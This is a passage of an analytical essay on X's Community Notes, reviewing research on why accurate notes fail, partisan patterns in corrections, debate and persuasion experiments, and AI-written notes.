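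However, only two of the 11 good notes appeared. The posts left uncorrected included claims that the 2020 election was stolen and selectively edited footage of Trump, so good notes failed whether the correction was unwelcome to the right or the left. Eleven notes are a tiny sample, and the researchers themselves judged which ones were good. Still, weak notes can't explain why those nine failed, or why the 51 accurate notes about Pratt did. The Center did not grade the tone of the notes on its 209 posts, so weak notes could explain those cases only if they were so clumsy or hostile that fair-minded raters rejected accurate information.

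Delay has a clearer effect on how many people see a correction than on whether it passes. De la Fuente and colleagues found that notes appeared a median of 15.6 hours after the misleading post. By then, most of the people who will see the post have usually seen it. In the Center's sample, the 20 posts that displayed notes had 50 million views, while the notes had just under 4 million.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes that reached Helpful status in early 2025 did so within 4 hours and 47 minutes of submission. A late note may be less likely to reach that status because fewer people are still looking at the post and willing to rate it. But the notes about Pratt had received plenty of ratings within days, so lateness probably doesn't explain why they failed.

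Notes are delayed partly because writers have to wait for someone to publish the facts in a usable form. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the results of an AI system DiResta later built, which looks for requests for notes about US elections, searches for evidence and drafts corrections that she approves before submitting. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials sometimes explain an incident on Facebook or X, where the bot can't always retrieve the explanation, so it has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat the information elsewhere. On election day, officials are too busy to answer every rumor. DiResta also found that even accurate, neutrally worded drafts weren't guaranteed to be published, the same problem the human writers had in June.

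How researchers chose their samples also affects the figures. The Center and NewsGuard looked for false claims about elections, which are among the hardest posts to correct, and DiResta picked a conspicuous failure, so 74% and 93% are not estimates of how many accurate notes X withholds in general. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared every note that matched the election keywords, so the gaps they found in four countries don't depend on anyone's choice of examples.

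### Small groups of raters

A small minority of raters could also deliberately block a correction. Truong and colleagues simulated "bad raters", who rated unhelpful notes honestly but marked down notes that they recognized as good enough to publish. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, none of the helpful notes got through, even though the bad raters had not coordinated. X's algorithm tries to filter out people whose ratings often conflict with the eventual verdicts, but at that point there were enough bad raters to shift the verdicts and escape the filter. The simulations do not estimate how many such raters X has.

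There is some direct evidence of influencers trying to get notes removed. De la Fuente and colleagues describe one with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event" and, after a note appeared, urged followers to vote it down. Within an hour the note received a surge of unhelpful ratings and disappeared. Another commentator, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals during 2024, and half of the posts concerned no longer display a note. The researchers couldn't be sure that the appeals caused the removals. They also looked for foreign influence operations and found no strong evidence that any had worked.

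A small group can also have a large influence without organizing, by rating far more than everyone else. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of all ratings. On posts by people whose party the researchers could identify, the most active tenth of raters were more polarized than the rest and leaned toward defending Republicans. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes with Helpful status lost it.

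When Nudo and colleagues removed the ten raters, 4,587 notes, 3% of the total, lost their Helpful status. This is better evidence that verdicts are fragile than that hyperactive raters block corrections, since these notes had Helpful status while the ten took part. Measuring blocking would require counting the accurate notes that gained Helpful status after the removal. The study also changed only the ratings, although on X other people might have rated more once the busiest raters had left.

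### Agreement that does not last

Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 to see how often notes lose Helpful status after gaining it. X displayed 43,782 of them at some point, and 13,202 of those, or 30.2%, later disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear, while those on posts about science or the economy were less likely. Notes under posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes under posts by right-leaning ones.

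This is a substantial risk for a note that has already won agreement, but it accounts for little of the overall failure. About 407,000 of the notes in the data were not on display at the end of the study, and only 3% of those had ever appeared.

To find out why notes disappear, Chuai and colleagues examined ratings in the four hours before and after each note went on display. They grouped raters by whether their past ratings resembled those of the note's author. The number of ratings rose sharply after display. Like-minded raters became more favorable and opposed raters less favorable, and both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. Opposed raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. When the researchers reran the algorithm without opposed raters' post-display ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of other notes.

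Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarized or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. That may be true, but removing a note's likeliest critics would raise the score of a bad note as well as a good one. Some notes may have crossed the threshold through a lucky run of early ratings, then fallen below it as a wider group of people saw them. The stronger evidence is that opposed raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which would be surprising if those raters had mainly been weeding out bad notes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish individual bias from ordinary partisan disagreement or from an organized campaign.

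### Disputed facts or an unwanted note

Even a sincere "not helpful" rating doesn't necessarily mean the rater disputes the facts. Someone may accept every word of a note and still think the post doesn't need it, perhaps because the post is a joke or an opinion, or because the note corrects a minor detail. So when a rule requiring cross-camp agreement blocks a note, the camp that resisted the note may still accept its facts.

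Contributors often disagree about whether a post needs a note. They can write a note arguing that it doesn't, and these are the 27% of notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data that do not call a post misleading. X never displays them. Not all of these notes reflect disagreement about need alone, because a person who believes a false post will also argue that it needs no correction.

The reasons raters give are more informative. Anyone who rates a note as unhelpful can tick boxes explaining why, including that the information is incorrect or that the post doesn't need a note. X publishes these answers along with the ratings. A researcher could take notes known to be accurate, group the raters by viewpoint, and compare which boxes each camp ticked. If the resisting camp mostly chose "incorrect", the dispute would be about facts. Some partisans would presumably tick any convenient box, so the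 researcher would need to check the answers against the raters' behavior on other notes. The counts of failed corrections have not used this information. DiResta's data contained no individual ratings, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate recorded only the number of ratings.

De la Fuente and colleagues came closest to separating the two issues by judging whether each note was necessary as well as accurate. The nine notes they judged good that never won agreement are therefore better evidence of a problem than the low rates for Musk and the Harris campaign. A campaign account mostly posts slogans, attacks and speech clips, and a reasonable person in either party might think many of them need no note.

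The Pratt posts are harder to explain in that way. They used a specific number that anyone could check to accuse election officials of fraud. Eight of the notes defended the number as correct, so at least some contributors disputed the facts. It is also hard to see why someone who accepted the correction would think readers of the accusation didn't need it.

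## How accurate the agreed verdicts are, and whom they correct

The case for a cross-camp rule is that the notes both camps endorse should be the ones that persuade. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that ordinary fact-checkers find and correct false claims without asking whether the correction will change anyone's mind. A note that only camp A supports may be accurate, but if most believers in the false claim belong to camp B, it is unlikely to persuade them.

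That argument would have little value if the notes that passed were often wrong. It would also be weaker if the rule achieved agreement by correcting both camps equally often, regardless of what each posted.

### Accuracy of displayed notes

The best-known expert check of Community Notes concerns COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues published it in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, and UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* summarizes it. They found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccination among 45,783 notes from the year to December 12, 2023. Contributors wrote far more than 45,783 notes, so that total presumably counts only those with Helpful status.

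A team that included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist judged a random sample of 205 notes and found 97.5% entirely accurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. Another 2% were partly accurate, meaning they dealt with conclusions scientists still debate, and one note (0.5%) was inaccurate. The reviewers agreed about accuracy 96% of the time before they discussed their differences. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

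Many of the posts were easy to debunk, though. The notes mostly addressed alleged side effects (51%) and conspiracy theories (37%), and one of the researchers said they typically dealt with "obvious misinformation". In *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, Allen and Ayers partly credit the high accuracy to this focus on clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines contain mind-controlling 5G chips. Someone can oppose vaccine mandates and still reject that claim, so the evidence against it doesn't much favor either political camp.

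A newer comparison, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), covers all subjects and is less favorable to the notes. It uses requests from early 2026 in which users asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post was true, and checks whether X had displayed a note on the same post. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok judged about half of the posts false, so roughly 80% of the posts with displayed notes were ones it had judged false. More than a third of the notes on the other 20% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim, so about one displayed note in eight directly contradicted Grok's verdict.

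Grok's verdicts are a much weaker test of accuracy than those of a panel of doctors. Wack and Warren cite a test in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on only 57.9% of 188 posts. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another on only 59.3%, so many of these posts must have been hard to judge. Where Grok and the notes conflict, Grok is probably wrong in some cases, and experts may disagree in others. Displayed notes may well be almost always right about plain falsehoods and less reliable about everything else.

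### Trust in notes and in fact-checkers' labels

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 36 posts from X, half of them misleading, to a politically balanced group of 1,810 Americans. Some participants saw the posts alone. For others, every misleading post carried a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or the text of a real note that people with different viewpoints had agreed on. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for the expert flags, 0.57 for the community flags and 0.63 for the notes.

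Attributing a flag with no explanation to the community instead of experts lowered trust slightly, but adding an explanation raised it. Both camps trusted notes more than expert flags. For misleading posts that suited the participant's own side, replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust more among Biden supporters (6.4 percentage points) than among Trump supporters (2.3 points).

The experiment compared an unexplained expert label with an explained note and, as *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out, didn't test context written by professional fact-checkers. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, made a fairer comparison. They showed 102 X users false claims about homelessness, followed by either a mock Community Note or a mock Reuters fact-check, both with explanations. Participants' average confidence in the false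 claims fell from 55.0% to 47.4% after the notes and from 55.4% to 49.2% after the Reuters checks, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

This small study measured belief, not trust, and the researchers chose homelessness partly because it isn't highly politically charged. Still, the two experiments together support explaining corrections more than requiring cross-camp agreement. Neither experiment compared notes that won agreement with equally clear notes that didn't, which would be necessary to show that the agreement rule itself made a difference.

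### Whose posts the notes correct

A cross-camp rule requires agreement on each note separately. It does not track how often each camp is corrected, so it does not push the totals toward equality.

Notes rated Helpful appear far more often on posts by Republicans than on posts by Democrats. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's politics from the accounts that person followed, and used a language model for unclear cases. Of the 19,569 notes that reached Helpful status, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans, or 2.3 for every one on a post by a Democrat.

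That ratio is the product of two smaller ones. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats' posts, and the notes on Republicans' posts succeeded about 1.5 times as often (10.4% versus 6.8%). What people choose to annotate therefore explains about half of the imbalance.

Renault and colleagues found that Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, even after the Republican share rose under Musk. The volume of posting therefore doesn't explain why Republicans are corrected more often. It also can't explain why a note succeeds once someone has proposed it. After the researchers accounted for the post's topic and the author's followers, verification and activity, the odds of success were 63% higher for a note on a Republican's post than for one on a Democrat's.

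A more serious possibility is that left-leaning contributors outnumber right-leaning ones. People tend to write notes about their opponents, so this imbalance would produce extra notes on Republicans' posts. Renault and colleagues reply that the bridging algorithm should shrink such an imbalance, but Republicans' posts accounted for 60% of proposed notes and 70% of successful ones. This is a good answer to the charge that one camp outvoted the other. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that Republican raters are more willing than Democratic raters to correct their own side, which would produce the same pattern even if both parties misled equally often.

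There is little sign of that. In the trust experiment, Trump supporters were more skeptical of fact-checks in general, although volunteers on X may differ from survey participants. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that American notes citing professional fact-checkers succeeded 26.9% of the time when written by right-leaning contributors and 17.6% when written by left-leaning ones. Since contributors mostly write about the other side's posts, left-leaning raters evidently accept many corrections of their own camp when the evidence is good.

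The two parties may also post different kinds of misleading content. Republicans' posts received 81.9% of the successful notes on health, their highest share on any topic, and 63.7% on the economy, their lowest, though these categories are broad. If misleading posts by Republicans are more often flatly false and those by Democrats more often selective or exaggerated, raters will agree more easily about the Republicans' posts. The 2.3 ratio would then fairly measure the difference in falsehoods that both camps recognize, but overstate the difference in misleading posts of all kinds.

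#### Deleted posts

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap in their American data, where X displayed a note on 12.9% of the annotated posts by right-leaning users and 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. They caution against relying heavily on this gap, because researchers can identify an author only if the post still exists. If left-leaning users are quicker to delete a post once a note appears, more of their corrected posts will be missing from the count.

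To estimate the size of this bias, they used each note's position on the viewpoint line as a stand-in for the missing author's politics. By this measure, left-leaning authors had deleted 45.2% of their posts with Helpful notes, and right-leaning authors 35.9%. For other annotated posts, the deletion rates were 19.3% on the left and 16.9% on the right. Correcting for all four rates raises the left's figure to 11.8% and the right's to about 16%, which lowers the ratio of the right's rate to the left's from 1.55 to about 1.35. Deletion would explain the entire gap only if left-leaning authors had deleted around 60% of their posts with Helpful notes.

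The same correction would lower the ratio found by Renault and colleagues from 2.3 to about 2, but the correction may be too small. A note that wins agreement usually lies near the middle of the line, where its position is a poor guide to the author's politics. Misclassified authors would make the two camps' deletion habits look more alike than they are. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that notes on the two sides of the line succeed at statistically indistinguishable rates, which is some evidence against the claim that notes on Republicans' posts do better. That comparison includes deleted posts, but it has the same weakness near the middle of the line.

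Republicans probably are corrected more often, though how much more is uncertain. Recording posts as soon as someone proposes a note, before the author has a reason to delete them, would settle much of the dispute. The rule clearly doesn't guarantee each camp an equal share of corrections. Any false balance it creates comes from the individual questions on which it gives no verdict.

### Averaging the two camps

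Researchers have also used politically mixed crowds without requiring the camps to agree. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues took 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 ordinary Americans rated the articles after reading only their headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. *Crowds can effectively identify misinformation at scale*, a 2024 review by Martel and colleagues, describes similar results from other studies.

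*Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) defines a balanced score as the midpoint between Democrats' average rating and Republicans' average rating. The bridging score in the invented example uses the same midpoint, so the two methods differ mainly in how they treat middling scores. The panel's scores run from false to true, so a cutoff at 0.5 gives every statement a verdict. In the bridging example, a note passed only if the midpoint reached 0.60, and a wide range of scores below that led to no verdict. Panel members also rate every statement the researchers give them, so the resisting camp can't block a verdict by declining to rate.

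Suppose people rate, from 0 to 1, how true it is that there is no evidence Russia changed any votes in 2016. If Republicans average 0.85 and Democrats 0.30, the balanced score is 0.575, so averaging correctly labels the statement true. If Republicans instead average 0.70 and Democrats 0.15, the balanced score is 0.425, and averaging wrongly labels it false. The cross-camp rule gives no verdict in either case. With the parties reversed, the same numbers could describe the statement that Georgia's hand recount confirmed Biden's win.

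On a one-sided question, averaging gets the answer right only if the camp that accepts the correct answer is further above 0.5 than the resisting camp is below it. The outcome therefore depends on which camp is more confident, regardless of which one the evidence supports. The result from Allen, Arechar and colleagues doesn't show how often averaging fails. A strong correlation across 207 articles could come mostly from articles that both parties judged sensibly, with the failures concentrated among the few that divided them.

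### Errors of silence and errors of assertion

A system makes an error of assertion when it endorses something false, and an error of silence when it gives no verdict although the evidence supports one. Averaging produces a verdict on every question, which risks errors of assertion on divisive ones. Requiring agreement avoids many of those errors but leads to more errors of silence. As one would expect from such a rule, the vaccine notes are highly accurate, and a large number of accurate notes never reach the required agreement.

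People who defend this trade-off argue that showing no note protects trust, since a missing note offends hardly anyone. Allen and Ayers similarly say that a "less is more" approach preserved trust in Community Notes, though they don't test this. A survey experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues offers mild support. Participants trusted fact-checks slightly less when the post suited their own side (0.58) than when it suited the other side (0.62). But the notes in that experiment had already won cross-camp agreement, so it can't show how much trust X would lose by displaying accurate notes that one camp had resisted.

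The main reply is that readers who know X puts notes on misleading posts may assume that a post without a note has been checked and found accurate. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

Drolsbach and colleagues tested the effect with notes. Participants who saw notes on the misleading posts rated the accurate, unlabeled posts as 3.2 percentage points less misleading than the control group did. The shift was 5.2 points with expert flags. So readers treat a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate, though less strongly than a missing flag. That inference was correct in this experiment because every misleading post carried a correction. The experiment therefore did not test how readers judge false posts that the system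 failed to label, which is the case that matters most for one-sided questions.

On X, the absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is true. Among the posts that people asked Grok about and that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 48.6% false. Given the rates at which X displayed notes, learning that a post had none would lower the chance of a false verdict only to about 47.2%, so a reader who assumes that such posts are true will be wrong nearly half the time. Most notes also appeared after people had begun asking Grok about the post. Of the 968 posts with displayed notes, only 55 had one before the first request, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after it.

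An accurate post that people doubt also gets, at best, no visible note. If someone correctly reports the result of Georgia's hand recount, or the Senate committee's finding about 2016, and the resisting camp calls it a lie, a note defending the post will stay hidden even if both camps endorse it. According to its documentation, X plans to make these notes eligible for Helpful status. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and 60.6% of the ratings they received were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading.

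## Whether evidence and better wording win over the resisting camp

An error of silence does less harm if it is temporary. If a resisting camp first rejects an accurate answer but accepts it after a fuller argument or a better draft, the cross-camp rule has only raised the standard of proof, whereas if nothing persuades the camp, the rule has given it a veto. Researchers have tested how well arguments persuade people, using debates, persuasion experiments and AI-written notes, but rarely on questions that one party tends to get wrong.

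### Debates with COVID-19 skeptics

In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues recorded each judge's first answer, then showed the judge three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Judges could question the debaters but couldn't open the sources they cited, which ranged from academic papers to misinformation sites. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

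Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in each group. Rahman and colleagues also report that accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics. These differences are easy to mistake for the gains from debate.

| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
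| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The margin for mainstream judges is large mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. The skeptics improved under both methods, and their 4.7-point margin was not statistically significant.

The published percentages also imply how often debate corrected a mistake. Skeptics began with the wrong answer in 82 debate sessions and ended with the right one in 38 of them, or 46%. Mainstream judges corrected theirs in 36 of 83 sessions, or 43%. Debate also led skeptics to abandon 17% of their correct answers and mainstream judges to abandon 13%.

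A consultant who argued for the truth was more persuasive than a debate. Skeptics who began with the wrong answer switched 72% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. But consultants who defended the wrong answer also talked skeptics out of 39% of their correct answers and mainstream judges out of about 60%. Debate is the safer method when nobody knows which advocate is right. If the answer is known, though, adding an opponent may make it harder to win over the resisting camp.

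The two groups began almost equally accurate, so most of the claims probably weren't strongly one-sided. Some concerned whether men often produce more antibodies than women, or whether flight helped bats evolve defenses against viruses, and someone who distrusts vaccines has no particular reason to be wrong about either. Others, such as one about hydroxychloroquine, were closer to the political fight over the pandemic, but the averages combine the two kinds.

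Debate corrected 62% of wrong first answers when the judge's confidence was below 40 on a 0–100 scale, but only 33% when it was above 70. A partisan who is sure that the other side stole an election is probably more like the more confident judges.

The judges were also unusually conscientious. The researchers picked 51 of the original 68 for the debates because they had shown thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning during the consultancy sessions. A platform that relies on volunteers can't count on the same care from the resisting camp.

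### Judges who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made sure that about half of their judges started with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Judges first picked one of two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each judge took part in only one debate.

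The study, published in October 2026, had 507 human participants across five experiments. Among the 92 in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who had a consultancy session instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

People who began with the correct general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2% on the specific question, and those who began with the false one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The second group's larger gain narrowed the gap, but it comes from only 45 people and was not statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

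Even after the debate, the people who began with a false belief were wrong more often than right, so a rule that required a majority of each group would still have rejected the typical correct answer. The midpoint of the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.57, still below the 0.60 required by the bridging rule in the earlier invented example. These figures are averages over many questions, so some correct answers would have passed and others would have fallen well short.

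Majority voting didn't solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges' answers in threes and took the majority, groups in which most judges held the false general belief chose correctly 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% after it. Discussion didn't help either. In a separate condition, people who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups were 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% accurate after it.

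These judges were mistaken, but few had much reason to resist the evidence. Someone who wrongly thinks fusion has never worked in a laboratory can change their mind without conceding anything to a political opponent. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects, partly because they think polarized topics often lack an objective answer. Some polarized topics do have one, as Georgia's hand recount shows, and an experiment on those would be a much better test of whether the resisting camp can be persuaded.

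### AI judges in place of people

Real partisans are expensive to recruit, so a developer who needed many thousands of verdicts might use AI models to simulate judges from both camps. Rahman and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After debate, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8% of the time.

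Simulated skeptics who are more accurate than real ones are good if the aim is accuracy, but they could make the resisting camp look easier to persuade than it is. The simulated skeptics gave the same verdict as the human skeptics in 64.8% of debates, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o without a profile matched the human skeptics in 70.4%, so telling the model what skeptics believe didn't help it predict their verdicts.

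Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on 184 claims about climate change, a subject that divides the American parties more clearly than most of the COVID-19 claims. A consultant defending the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have scored about 80%. The test had no human judges, so it can't show whether debate would persuade a person who rejects the evidence on warming.

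In the newer study, AI judges were often harder to persuade than people. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. After debate, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was assigned the false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was assigned the true one. With the false belief, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

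Part of this may be due to the instructions, which told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Models with no assigned belief had mixed results too. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A simulated camp's resistance to persuasion evidently depends a good deal on the model and the prompt, so its verdicts are a poor guide to whether real people would use a veto.

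### Equal persuasion, unequal endorsement

Studies of political persuasion are closer to the disputes where a cross-camp rule is most likely to fail. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) draws on a series of randomized trials in which people received persuasive information about politics. Partisans on both sides shifted their views in the direction of the information by roughly the same amount. Backfire, in which unwelcome information strengthens people's original views, was rare to nonexistent.

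This is strong evidence against the idea that partisans don't respond to evidence they dislike. But two groups that move equally far in the same direction stay just as far apart, and a cross-camp rule depends on where people end up.

To see how much this matters, suppose people endorse a statement when their confidence in it is above 50. Camp A's average confidence is 70, camp B's is 20, and confidence within each camp follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Each argument raises everyone's confidence by 10 points. The last column scores the statement as in the earlier example of bridging, counting an endorsement as 1 and anything else as 0.

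| Arguments heard | Camp A endorsing | Camp B endorsing | Intercept (0.40 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 2% | 0.27 |
| One | 98% | 9% | 0.33 |
| Two | 99.6% | 25% | 0.42 |

The first argument moves camp B as much as it moves camp A, but 91% of camp B still does not endorse the statement, and it fails. If camp B's average had started at 45, the same argument would have raised its endorsement from 37% to 63%. The effect of persuasion on a cross-camp score therefore depends heavily on how many people in the resisting camp are already close to changing their minds.

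The statement passes after a second argument, although the camps' average confidence is still 50 points apart. In this example, the rule only increases the number of arguments needed. That assumes the second argument adds as much as the first, but in practice it may repeat points that people have already heard and discounted. If each new argument had only a third of the effect of the one before, camp B's average confidence would never reach 35, fewer than 16% of its members would endorse the statement, and the statement would never pass.

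Evidence may also persuade people less when the setting is hostile. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* cites several recent experiments in which partisans accepted information that contradicted their opinions, but reports a weaker effect when the sides are hostile to each other. A post accusing the other party of cheating is probably a hostile setting for a correction. Rating a note also helps decide what other people see, so someone who privately finds the note more plausible than before may still not want to help it appear.

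#### Conversations with AI

AI systems can tailor their replies to a person's objections, which a fixed message can't do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on an issue from a politically balanced set of 707. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive.

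In a related Nature study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, short chatbot conversations moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 US election, chatbots arguing for the opposing candidate moved Harris voters toward Trump and Trump voters toward Harris. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the effects may differ in an ordinary campaign.

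The two camps don't always shift by the same amount. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary conversations with a model had no detectable effect on which side of a policy question people chose. When the researchers told the model to argue for a side, the conversations shifted people's choices by more than ten percentage points. People whose party opposed that side moved less than others, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but the difference was statistically reliable only in the pooled data. If that pattern is general, the resisting camp starts further from endorsement and also moves less toward it.

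These experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's minds on political questions, but the models succeeded in whichever direction the researchers chose. The most persuasive chatbots supplied the most information and also the most misinformation, according to Science News, and Vargiu and Nai report that inaccuracies were especially common when chatbots supported right-wing positions. A resisting camp that changes its mind has therefore not necessarily moved toward the truth, which is a problem for any rule that scores arguments by how much they change beliefs.

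### Notes written by AI

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. Human raters still decide which notes appear (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). AI notes carry a label, so raters can tell them from human ones. AI-written notes are a good place to check whether better sources and calmer wording can win over a resisting camp.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include outlets on the left, center and right. Another decided whether a note was warranted and, if so, wrote one meant to be helpful to people with different viewpoints. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

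Every group found AI notes helpful more often than human notes. On average, left-leaning raters found AI notes helpful 79.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for human notes. The figures were 89.6% and 76.8% for raters near the middle, and 73.1% and 67.5% for right-leaning raters.

The improvement varied much more among raters than those averages suggest. Li and Bakker also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences among individual notes and raters. Its estimates imply that AI authorship added about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale to the ratings of left-leaning and neutral raters, but only 0.01 to those of right-leaning raters. When the model treats viewpoint as continuous, the AI advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right and about 1.0 on the left, and raters beyond those points preferred human notes. Strong partisans, especially on the right, therefore showed the smallest gains,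 and they are the most likely to resist a correction of their own side.

#### Late notes and small samples of ratings

Despite their better ratings, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached Helpful status and were displayed, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing explains at least part of this gap. An AI writer can't respond to a post until enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note right away. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes attract more ratings, and the scoring formula holds down the intercept of a note with few ratings. The median AI note received 22 ratings, and the median human note received 51.

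Li and Bakker tried several ways around this problem. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached Helpful status. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes did. Neither difference was statistically significant.

They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post, so that each of those notes had the same raters. AI notes then had a higher average score, 0.21 compared with 0.18. But so few ratings remained that only about 2% of either kind of note reached Helpful status, and the difference between the two shares could easily have been chance. Together, the comparisons suggest that raters liked the AI writer's notes somewhat better, with no clear improvement in how often the notes reached Helpful status.

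#### Politics and war

A second evaluation seems to show a far larger advantage. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, covers 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts over seven months. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI notes also did better on divisive subjects. X displayed 15.8% of AI notes about politics and 5.7% of human ones, a wider relative gap than the overall one. For war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%, a slightly narrower relative gap than the overall one.

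These numbers come from notes on different sets of posts, which may explain most of the gap. AI writers work on posts that users have already flagged, while people can write notes on any post. On the posts that Li and Bakker studied, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, about twice the overall human rate that R Street Institute found. People apparently also do much better on the kind of post that AI writers choose.

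The human total also includes notes arguing that a post needs no correction. X never displays these notes, and AI accounts can't write them. Such notes make up 17.6% of the human total, and leaving them out raises the human success rate from 8.9% to nearly 11%.

R Street Institute also reports the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a verdict, which was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. This measure is of little use for one-sided questions because it leaves out every note that X's polarization filter blocked, such as one that one camp liked and the other rejected.

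Li and Bakker's comparison by topic is more useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI advantage was 0.17 for health, 0.11 for politics and elections, and 0.07 for international conflicts. When they restricted the analysis to posts with both kinds of note, the advantage was 0.10 for politics and still 0.07 for conflicts. AI notes therefore kept an advantage on divisive topics, although it was smaller on war than on most other subjects. But these estimates are for raters at the center of the political scale. They show that moderates preferred AI notes about elections, but not whether the camp whose story a note contradicted did too.

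#### What critics still objected to

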